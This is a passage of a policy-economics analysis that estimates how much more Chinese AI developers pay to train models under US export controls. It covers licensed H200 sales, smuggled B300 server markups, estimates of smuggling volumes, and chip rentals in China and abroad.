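The H200 has neither weakness, and IFP's formula gives a premium of only 45 per cent at late-2025 rental prices. The 2026 terms of sale could change that figure, and few buyers in mainland China have been able to get the chip.

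The US government takes a 25 per cent charge on H200 sales to China, and how much of it Nvidia and its customers each pay depends on their bargaining. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) argued that Nvidia might be able to raise prices enough to recover the whole charge, because chips were scarce. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a price of about $450,000 for Nvidia's own H200 server but adds that nobody outside the deals knows what Chinese buyers pay, since they may get bulk discounts.

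If Nvidia absorbed the charge, the premium would stay at 45 per cent. If buyers paid an extra 25 per cent on the chips alone, which are about 60 per cent of a server's cost, the premium would rise to about 59 per cent. If they paid the extra 25 per cent on whole servers, the premium would be about 67 per cent.

**Volumes.** The American cap of 100,000 H200s per company was generous for a single training run, since 100,000 chips running at 35 per cent utilisation would finish 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. Washington approved almost 900,000 in total, which was also large compared with Nvidia's sales of the chip in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate of about two million such sales by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to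 China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

Sales on this scale could in principle raise prices for unrestricted buyers, which would lower the premium. TechInsights expected Chinese orders to compete directly with existing customers' orders. IFP later found only weak public evidence that selling existing stocks of H200s at current prices would take supply from American buyers, because global sales of Hopper chips had been low since early 2025.

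Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers had grown by July 2026 with little effect on deliveries. The first sizeable shipments came in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s.

Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese-made chips. Regulators told them they could ship to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* noted that Hong Kong cannot power the chips. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting there would draw about 765 megawatts if all were installed in servers.

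The reported 600,000 chips are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by mid-July, and Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, Nvidia sold them for at most $4,000 each. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000. Nvidia may have sold most of the chips to server makers in other countries and counted the revenue there, or the stock in Hong Kong may be much smaller than reported. If the stock is smaller, Beijing's import policy is holding back fewer chips than the reports suggest and accounts for less of the mainland's shortage.

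Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* quotes a Chinese commentator who had expected China to import very few H200s, if any, as with the H20, because it did not trust the United States to keep supplying the chips. Nvidia's unexplained halt to shipments gives that worry some support.

The little evidence available on H200 prices in mainland China suggests a steep rise. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a tender on 21 October in which Northwestern Polytechnical University chose a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. The university agreed to pay more for a bare card than other buyers had paid per chip for a complete H200 server, which was about $56,000 based on ChinaTalk's price. The university is on an American trade blacklist and the tender did not show where the cards came from, so the price may include a smuggler's markup.

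EconoTimes also found that a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server in late October was about three times its level a year earlier. If the earlier quote was close to $450,000, the new one would be about $1.35 million. IFP's formula would then give a premium of about 230 per cent, even with the price of B300 servers raised by 58 per cent, in line with their rents. The quote does not show that anyone bought a server at that price.

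ByteDance and Tencent are better off than these prices suggest. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H200s would finish the reference run in about five and a half months, and if the companies paid close to the world price, their premium would be 45 to 67 per cent. A mainland developer without an allocation has to pay the open-market price.

### The argument that efficiency made the controls cheap

DeepSeek-V3 led many people to believe that the controls had backfired. They argue that the chip shortage forced Chinese developers to become efficient, which saved them more than the controls cost. Zhao and colleagues report that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek says its model performs at least as well.

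The argument confuses the number of FLOP needed to train a model with the price of a FLOP. Training cost is the product of the two. Better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP, while export controls raise the price. If a run costs $100 million on B300s and $145 million on H200s, a method that needs a tenth of the FLOP cuts the bills to $10 million and $14.5 million, but the premium is still 45 per cent.

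The premium is smaller in dollars when training runs are cheap. Even at the upper estimate of 31 per cent, the H800's slow links added only about $1.3 million to the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3. But developers rarely keep the savings from greater efficiency. A company that can get ten times as much out of each FLOP has a strong reason to train a larger model, and it then pays the premium on a large number of FLOP again.

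Efficient methods also spread. DeepSeek published its designs and released its code for FP8 arithmetic and communication between experts, so any American developer could use them on faster chips. Some of the methods had come from outside China. Nvidia's chips had supported FP8 training for some time, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites earlier mixture-of-experts models, including Google's GShard.

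The papers only partly support the argument that the controls led DeepSeek to methods it would not otherwise have found, and that the gains from those methods should be subtracted from the controls' cost. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers and avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's slow links, but these measures mostly recovered speed that an H100 owner would not have lost. The methods that cut arithmetic and memory use were already in the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V2, and would save money on any chip. Zhao and colleagues present them partly as a way for small teams to compete with companies that own tens of thousands of chips, and small teams in any country would have that reason to economise. Scarcity may still have strengthened the incentive, but neither paper shows how much.

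The objection would be stronger if Chinese companies kept their advances secret. Somala, who favours tighter controls, calculates that if China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but ran models 30 times as efficiently, it could do about twice as much inference in total. He takes the factor of 30 from DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. The calculation holds only until American developers catch up, and DeepSeek released R1 openly. Somala adds that Chinese companies could keep future advances to themselves. That would give them a real cost advantage in reaching a given level of ability, but they would still pay as much per FLOP as before.

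Somala also replies that DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence about the current controls, because controls take one to two years to have their full effect. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which companies could buy legally until the rules tightened in October 2023. Developers with H800s paid at most about 30 per cent extra, while those who had to buy H20s instead paid several times the normal price. But a lag alone can explain away almost any apparent failure of the controls, and by late 2026 three years have passed since the rules tightened, which is longer than the lag Somala describes.

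DeepSeek's own account suggests that efficiency did not make up for the missing chips. In an interview that IFP quotes, its chief executive said that money had "never been the problem" but that the bans on advanced chips were. The company designed its network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that it installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

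## Smuggled chips and their markups

A mainland developer that cannot import H200s has to buy smuggled chips. In late November 2026 grey-market dealers in Shenzhen asked $3 million to $3.4 million for a server of eight B300s, which costs about $550,000 in the United States. At those prices smuggled servers add roughly 320 to 370 per cent to the cost of a training run, up from about 14 per cent a year earlier.

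In outline, a company outside China buys the servers legally, and intermediaries forward them to the mainland through other countries. Resale inside China is legal, and *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the American computer-hardware outlet Gamers Nexus, describes middlemen and repair shops that work fairly openly. Importing the servers is riskier. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), warns that brokers who help bring in smuggled servers could be charged as accomplices under Chinese law too.

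### Prices from 2023 to 2026

Evidence from the first year of the controls is thin. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, cited news reports that some A100s were reaching China illegally and that prices of Nvidia's processors there had risen substantially, but did not give a figure for the markup.

Epoch AI collected alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, and for two involving H100s it lists both the value at the manufacturer's price and the price in China. In one, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, or 2.1 times as much. In the other, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, or 1.3 times as much. The price per chip in China was almost the same in both cases, at $51,500 and $47,900, and in a third case 2,400 chips sold for $50,000 each.

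The two markups differ because they assume different normal prices. The first assumes $25,000 a chip, the usual price of a bare H100. The second assumes $37,500, close to an eighth of the $306,000 that a complete eight-chip H100 server cost. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to prefer whole servers, which are ready to use and include interconnect chips that are also scarce. If all three lots were servers, the markup was 1.3 to 1.4 each time, and the figure of 2.1 compares servers in China with bare chips elsewhere. Epoch AI itself suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

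The reported markup on the B200 is also doubtful. In July 2025 a server with eight B200s cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, which the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES described as 50 per cent above the standard price. That implies a standard price of about $280,000 to $330,000. But IFP cited $400,000 to $500,000 for a server of older H200s in May 2025, and a B200 server is unlikely to have cost less, so the true markup was probably well below 50 per cent.

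The B300's prices are the best documented. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) gives prices for late 2025 and April 2026 that Reuters got from four people in the industry. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) relays Financial Times figures for June. From August, 财经杂志 has separate prices for servers in stock and for "forward" orders, which the seller promises to deliver weeks later. Prices for November and December come from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026); *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post report; and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which relays the South China Morning Post.

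| Date | Product | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Markup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | About 2,000 H100-class chips | $103 million | $50 million | 2.1 | Epoch AI |
| 2024–25 | 4,800 H100-class chips | $230 million | $180 million | 1.3 | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | B200 server | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 (implied) | 1.5 | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
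| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) | $550,000 | 2.1 | James |
| Early August 2026 | B300 server, forward | $1.35 million | $550,000 | 2.5 | 财经杂志 |
| 8 September 2026 | B300 server, forward | 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million) | $550,000 | 2.8 | 财经杂志 |
| September 2026 | B300 server, in stock | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $550,000 | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
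| 10 October 2026 | B300 server, in stock | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 server | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 5.1 | Downing |
| 25 November 2026 | B300 server | $3.0–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5.5–6.2 | Shalev |
| 3 December 2026 | B300 server | $3.0 million | $550,000 | 5.5 | 方 |

The dollar figures for yuan prices use the sources' own exchange rates, about 6.8 yuan to the dollar until June and 6.7 after that. The late November markups use $550,000, the midpoint of the range that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the Post.

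### How far to trust the quotes

Most of the prices reported since 2025 are asking prices, and nobody has shown that buyers paid them. 财经杂志 followed a broker who went to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. One evening he waited outside a hotel where the owners were supposedly staying, among 40 or 50 other people who all turned out to be middlemen too. The one owner he got close to would sell him a single server only if he also ordered eight for later delivery. He had just as much trouble finding buyers, and one who claimed to be rich sent a faked bank record. After two months the broker had not closed a sale.

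In such a market, several middlemen can advertise the same server, and some who quote a price have nothing to sell. Two reports a week apart conflict on whether B300 servers were available in Shenzhen. Vendors there quoted the Post's reporter prices for them in late November, but a reseller in the city told the South China Morning Post that they had long been out of stock and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s. The vendors may have been quoting prices for servers they had yet to find.

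The quotes are still useful, because separate reports agree on the trend and roughly on the level. The Post gave a price of $2 million for late September, close to the $2.2 million that 财经杂志 found that month. Prices per unit of computing power also match across chips, which would be unlikely if they were invented. In June an A100 server cost up to $82,000 in China, three times its earlier price, according to James. At the top price, that is about $33,000 per petaFLOP a second in FP16, the A100's fastest format for training. A B300 server at $1.2 million also cost about $33,000 per petaFLOP a second, in FP8.

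The best evidence of an actual deal is a purchase contract dated 8 September, which a buyer's agent showed to 财经杂志. It set a price of 10.3 million yuan per server including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. That was about a third less than the price of a server in stock that month. The agent said suppliers on his route wanted orders of at least 128 servers, so large companies probably pay closer to the forward price. If the same discount applied in late November, a forward order cost about $2.1 to $2.3 million per server, and the markup was about 4.

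### What the markup pays for

At the end of 2025, a B300 server cost about $85,000 more in China than in the United States, and that gap had to cover the whole cost of smuggling it, including middlemen, transport and the risk of losing the server. In late November 2026 the gap was about $2.5 million or more. Smugglers' costs have surely risen since 2025, but hardly thirtyfold, so most of the current markup must come from scarcity and the extra profit it allows.

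The broker in Shenzhen would have accepted about $5,000 per server, well under 1 per cent of the price. 财经杂志 found that the large profits went to transit companies based abroad. Each middleman adds a fee, but the chain also protects the people at either end, because an owner who never meets the buyer is harder to identify and report.

Tax can account for some of the gap. China charges 13 per cent value-added tax on ordinary imports from Hong Kong, and 财经杂志 described a deal for servers with AMD chips in which the buyer and seller argued over who would pay the last three percentage points. The September contract price included the tax. A company that can deduct it from the tax on its own sales effectively pays less than the quoted price, and for such a buyer the markup in late 2025 was close to zero.

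Smugglers also have to recover the cost of servers that customs officers seize. If officers seized one in ten, smugglers would have to sell the rest for about 11 per cent more to make up the loss. Seizures alone would explain a markup of 5.5 only if smugglers lost more than 80 per cent of their shipments. The risk of prison is harder to quantify, but it probably matters more, since it drives some sellers out of the trade.

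Buyers face a different risk, that the seller will break the contract. Prices rose so fast in 2026 that doing so could be profitable. 财经杂志's broker described a seller who had agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan before the price reached 13 million. The seller could pay the buyer a 30 per cent penalty, sell to someone else, and still make almost 4 million yuan more than under the original contract. The broker believed that most servers in stock had come onto the market this way. Buyers have little legal protection, because courts may not uphold contracts for goods of unlawful origin. In early 2025 a Shanghai customer guarded against this risk by paying about $3 million for a dozen Blackwell servers into escrow, where a third party holds the money until delivery, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

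The markup understates the cost of smuggled servers because they come without a warranty. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which should lower their price but leaves buyers to pay for repairs. Gamers Nexus found independent Chinese workshops that repair restricted chips and fit some with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. These workshops reduce the problem for single chips, but a cluster of thousands needs spare parts quickly and in quantity. If poor support kept 5 per cent of the servers idle, a training run would cost about 5 per cent more.

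### Why prices rose in 2026

American buyers paid only about 10 per cent more for a B300 server in April 2026 than in late 2025, so most of the rise in China had local causes. Industry sources cited by Pan and colleagues pointed first to law enforcement. In March American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and grey-market supply shrank. In August prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over illegal exports of advanced servers. The TechSpot article *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* noted that the Commerce Department also issued guidance that sellers still need a licence when the buyer's headquarters are in a restricted country.

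Part of the B300's markup results from Chinese policy, though it is hard to say how much. James describes a freeze at Chinese customs alongside the American crackdown. Pan and colleagues report that stalled H200 sales had pushed buyers towards the B300, and Beijing still limits H200 imports.

Demand grew at the same time. Morgan Stanley, an American bank, estimated that Chinese models' share of global AI use, measured in tokens, rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026. Use of models from the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March. Those companies need chips to run their trained models, and the B300 is especially good for this because it has fast FP4 arithmetic and a large memory. A developer who wants B300s for training has to outbid companies that earn money from every token they generate,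 so the price in China may be well above what the chip is worth for training alone.

American enforcement did not tighten in every respect. According to Shalev, the Commerce Department assigned export-control agents to guard Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Prices for smuggled chips still rose through the autumn, so any relief for smugglers was too small to stop the increase.

### Did the remote-access rule send more chips to China?

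The rule of 19 November left data centres outside China with chips they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. If those chips leaked into the grey market, prices there should have fallen. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were suddenly offering thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the hardware marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule, and two other people said the chips had been intended for data centres serving Chinese companies.

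None of them said that the chips were going to China, and prices suggest that few had arrived there by early December. A B300 server cost $2.8 million in China ten days before the rule took effect, and $3 million or more afterwards. Rents for B300s in China rose by almost 10 per cent from mid-November, while American rents fell. Surplus chips were evidently going to buyers outside China or were still unsold.

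Some servers could still reach the mainland in the coming months, since a company left with servers it cannot rent out has a reason not to question buyers closely. But the November rule's licence requirements for transit countries reduce the supply, and Stan notes reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

### From markup to premium

With IFP's cost shares, a markup of m on servers alone gives:

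relative cost = 0.71m + 0.29

The other 0.29 is networking and energy, which the formula leaves at their normal prices. The comparison is with an unrestricted buyer who uses the same chip.

| Markup on servers | When dealers charged about this much | Relative cost | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | B300, late 2025 | 1.14 | 14% |
| 1.5 | B200, July 2025, as reported | 1.36 | 36% |
| 2 | B300, June 2026 | 1.71 | 71% |
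| 2.8 | B300, forward order, September 2026 | 2.28 | 128% |
| 4 | B300, forward order, late November 2026 (estimate) | 3.13 | 213% |
| 5 | B300, early November 2026 | 3.84 | 284% |
| 5.5 | B300, late November 2026, lower quote | 4.20 | 320% |
| 6.2 | B300, late November 2026, higher quote | 4.69 | 369% |

The reference run costs about $59 million on servers the developer owns and would cost about $250 million to $275 million on servers bought at the late-November quotes. Finishing in 92 days takes 1,000 servers, which would cost $3 billion to $3.4 billion upfront in Shenzhen and about $550 million in the United States.

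These premiums depend on the American price of $550,000, which has barely moved while American rents have risen by more than half. If few buyers can get a server at that price, the baseline should be higher. If the American price had risen 58 per cent from its late-2025 level of $500,000, in line with rents, it would be $790,000. A $3 million B300 server would then carry a markup of 3.8 and give a premium of about 200 per cent, below the 230 per cent for a mainland H200 server on the same assumption. Dealers might also charge more for networking equipment, which would raise the premium. If the markup were 5.5 on both the server and the networking equipment, the premium would be about 405 per cent.

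The servers' resale value matters even more, because an owner's real cost is the value the servers lose during the run. A company that paid $1 million for a B300 server in April could have asked three times as much in November, so a run in between would have cost it nothing for hardware. A buyer in December risks losing the markup, because President Trump has said, according to 方, that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two to three years. If the markup vanished within two years, a server bought for $3 million would be worth about $285,000 at normal rates of depreciation. The owner would have lost about $2.7 million, ten times as much as an American owner, and the premium on runs over those two years would be about 650 per cent.

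The appeal of smuggled chips depends on which chips a developer can buy lawfully. Training on H200s bought at the world price carries a premium of 45 per cent, and smuggled B300s are cheaper to train on only while their markup stays below about 1.6. They were a better bargain than lawful H200s would have been in late 2025, when the markup was 1.2, but not by April 2026. Training on H20s carries a premium of about 460 per cent, and smuggled B300s would match that only at a markup of 7.5. A developer choosing between lawful H20s and smuggled B300s would therefore train more cheaply on the B300s, even at November's prices.

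### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch combined two separate estimates, one based on chips that left the legal supply chain and the other on chips that appeared for sale in China.

The first estimate starts from a list of alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

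Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the list, and both are uncertain. American prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but the indictment says explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI lists the remaining 50,000 as possibly diverted, although they are not necessarily in China.

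The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumes larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked the H20 and Chinese buyers turned to smuggled chips. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth in that period. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that companies smuggle without a dealer, which brings the total to about 700,000.

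Other researchers have made similar estimates. The table gives them in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

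CNAS's figure corresponds to about 140,000 actual chips. Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is higher largely because Epoch AI assumes that 83 per cent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 per cent and more of the slower A100s. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers' sales from CNAS.

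All three estimates are far above what researchers first expected. Grunewald and Aird estimated in 2023 that smugglers who aimed for large volumes could bring in about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025, with an upper limit of 200,000, if the American government took no new countermeasures. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000 chips. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of Nvidia's worldwide business, since 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but it understates the effect in China.

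The reference run needs 1,000 B300 servers, which hold 8,000 chips and are equivalent to about 18,000 H100s, less than 3 per cent of the smuggled total. Getting them into one place would be difficult. Dealers told reporters in 2024 that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one mentioned an order of 2,000. None of the three sales that Epoch AI lists with a resale price included as many as 8,000 chips. A buyer would have to combine several very large purchases, each at risk of seizure or default.

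Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025, before the Supermicro prosecution and the steep rise in prices. The higher prices could mean that fewer chips are getting through, or only that more buyers are competing for them. The Shenzhen reseller described empty shelves in December, which suggests that supply has fallen at least for the B300.

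## Renting chips inside China and abroad

A developer that needs 1,000 servers for three months has little reason to buy them if it can rent them. Rent is also a better guide than purchase price to the cost of one training run, because the developer pays only for the hours it uses. The rent includes a share of the servers' loss of value, the interest on any loan and the cost of idle hours, and usually covers networking and electricity too. A markup on rent therefore raises the whole bill by the same percentage, while a markup on servers applies to only about 71 per cent of it.

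Renting also leaves the supplier with the risks of ownership, including that a smuggled server breaks down without a warranty. In autumn 2025 the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rented five servers for a month from a small Beijing company. Under SIAT's *人工智能算力技术服务合同* (2025), the supplier maintained the machines around the clock at no extra charge. It also promised 99.5 per cent availability and owed three hours of credit for every hour of downtime beyond the 0.5 per cent allowed.

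### Rents in China and elsewhere, 2024 to April 2026

Chinese rents were low for years after the controls began. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that A100 servers cost less to rent in China than in the United States, although Washington had barred exports of the chip to China since 2022. SIAT paid 74,900 yuan for a month's use of each H200 server and 25,500 yuan for an A800 server, including tax. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) found that by late April 2026 the rent for a B300 server had reached as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract.

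The table converts these rents to dollars per chip-hour. Prices elsewhere come from IFP's late-2025 figures for the older chips and Liquid Compute's index for the B300. The April B300 figure is an estimate that assumes the index rose evenly from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026.

| Date | Chip | Rent in China | Rent elsewhere | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | A800 | $0.60 | $0.69 (A100) | SIAT |
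| Autumn 2025 | H200 | $1.77 | $2.82 | SIAT |
| April 2026 | B300 | up to $4.76 | about $6.00 | Pan and colleagues |

At SIAT's rent, the reference run would have cost about $70 million on H200s, 23 per cent less than the $91 million an unrestricted developer would have paid on B300s at the time, so the premium was negative. In April 2026 the run would have cost at most $84 million on B300s in China, compared with roughly $106 million elsewhere.

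These comparisons make renting in China look somewhat better than it is. Cloud companies usually charge less per hour for a month or a year than for a short rental, and the foreign prices may include more short rentals. SIAT rented only four H200 servers, while finishing the reference run in 92 days would take about 2,250 in one place, connected by a fast network. A one-year contract is also longer than a single run needs. Renting 1,000 B300 servers for a year at the April price would have cost about $334 million, and a developer would have needed other work for the remaining nine months.

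### How rents stayed low while resale prices rose

An owner with an idle server gains from renting it out at almost any price above its running costs. An H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so even at 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 10 yuan an hour, a tenth of what SIAT paid. Press reports in early 2025 described new Chinese data centres standing idle, whose owners had already paid for the chips. Idle machines scattered across small data centres were of little use for a big training run, however cheap they were, whereas a buyer of new servers from smugglers could put a large number of them in one building.

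Rents also depend on what owners expect servers to resell for. Ignoring electricity, a B300 server bought for 4 million yuan in late 2025 would earn back its price in 21 months at the April 2026 rent of 190,000 yuan a month, while one bought that April for 7 million yuan would take 37 months. The rent therefore suited owners who had bought early, and those who expected resale prices to keep rising, because they could collect rent and sell the server for more later. Dealers' quotes roughly tripled by late November, so owners who waited to sell did very well.

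Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies also rent chips to avoid owning Nvidia hardware, which they fear could bring American sanctions. Others looked for rentals because server prices had nearly doubled. In effect, large companies pay smaller, less visible ones to own the chips for them.

By the summer, the spare capacity was gone. Semafor reported a shortage of computing power across the Chinese technology sector and said the AI company Moonshot had combined capacity from several cloud providers to develop its Kimi K3 model. The price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) found that even gaming chips were in short supply. According to SMM (2026), a platform that had signed a long-term contract for Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 5,800 yuan a month in October 2025 was renting at 6,800 by July, and large clusters of the cards had sold out.

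The shortage was mainly of Nvidia chips, and Huawei's older 910B was much easier to get. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) gives rents of 13,500 to 22,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip server in July, less than SIAT had paid for A800s the previous autumn.

### The Moonshot contract

The best-documented rental of restricted chips inside China is disputed. Bloomberg reported on 10 November 2026 that Moonshot had agreed in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers, each with eight B300s, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). That is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350 per cent above the American rate.

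According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the servers Moonshot rents are in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. They belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank for the purchase and pledged the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

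Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. According to bangkokbiznews' *กำแพงชิปสหรัฐ ‘มีรอยรั่ว’* (2026), Bloomberg asked the company for comment on 3 November, and Moonshot's name then disappeared from the records in the official Chinese database. A borrower can get a loan more easily by offering a well-known customer's contract as security, so the financing papers alone are not enough to establish whether Moonshot agreed to the deal.

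Even if the documents are accurate, the 350 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the length of the contract is not public. The figure implies an American rate of about $450,000 per server. That is close to what a B300 server sells for in the United States, so Bloomberg may have compared several years of rent with a purchase price.

A 2026 contract signed elsewhere gives a fairer comparison. In August, btw.media reported that the cloud company Sharon AI had agreed to supply an unnamed AI platform for five years for $373 million, starting with 2,048 B300s. If the customer gets only those chips, it pays about $4.16 per chip-hour. The table shows how Moonshot's reported rent compares at different contract lengths.

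| Length of the Moonshot contract | Rent per chip-hour | Premium over the Sharon AI rate | Reference run at this rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $28.90 | about 600% | $510 million |
| 2 years | $14.45 | about 250% | $255 million |
| 3 years | $9.63 | about 130% | $170 million |
| 5 years | $5.78 | about 40% | $102 million |

A rental term of three to five years is the most plausible. In early August, dealers were asking $1.35 million for a B300 server to be delivered some weeks later. If the term were one year, the rent would have covered that price in eight months, and few customers would accept that when they could buy the server themselves. A term of three to five years implies a premium of 40 to 130 per cent, which is consistent with the premium of about 100 per cent for a developer that bought servers at $1.35 million each.

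The premium could be somewhat higher, because Sharon AI's customer may receive more than the first 2,048 chips for the price it pays. New Chinese contracts have probably become more expensive too, since the price of a server ordered in advance rose by more than half between early August and late November.

The servers in Qingyang have only 256 chips and would need almost eight years to complete the reference run, so Moonshot must have trained its largest models elsewhere. In July, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, one of its largest investors. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could finish the reference run in about 84 days.

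### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, the cheapest legal way for a Chinese company to use the best chips was to rent them abroad. According to TechSpot, a Singapore data-centre executive called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the latest hardware and had to comply with the controls.

The deals ranged widely in size. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai company that used a cluster in Jakarta to develop AI for finance and health. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reported that Tencent was the customer, through a third party, behind more than $1.2 billion of contracts with the Japanese company Datasection. The contracts gave Tencent a large share of about 15,000 Blackwell chips.

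Direct evidence on what Chinese customers paid abroad is thin, but they probably paid close to the world price. Foreign providers had bought their servers at the normal price, so they had no smuggler's markup to recover. They could also have rented the same chips to American or European customers, and a Chinese customer asked to pay much more could have gone to another provider. Tencent's contracts are consistent with this. They come to at least $80,000 per chip, or about $3 an hour if they last three years, which is a normal price for a long contract. The middleman's fee and the cost of moving data across borders would probably add a few per cent.

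Companies nevertheless kept buying smuggled servers at several times the American price. Some needed chips near their users or did not want to send their data abroad. A company that rented chips abroad could also lose access to them at short notice if Washington changed the rules.

### The remote-access rule and Nvidia's quota

Providers abroad were already cutting back on Chinese business before the government acted. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. If Nvidia measures that share in chips, a provider would need more than 16,300 to rent Chinese customers the 8,000 B300s that the reference run uses. Datasection, with 15,000, could have offered at most 7,350. By then Moonshot was looking further afield. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*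 (Hess, 2026) describes its search for Nvidia capacity held by specialist cloud companies in Europe.

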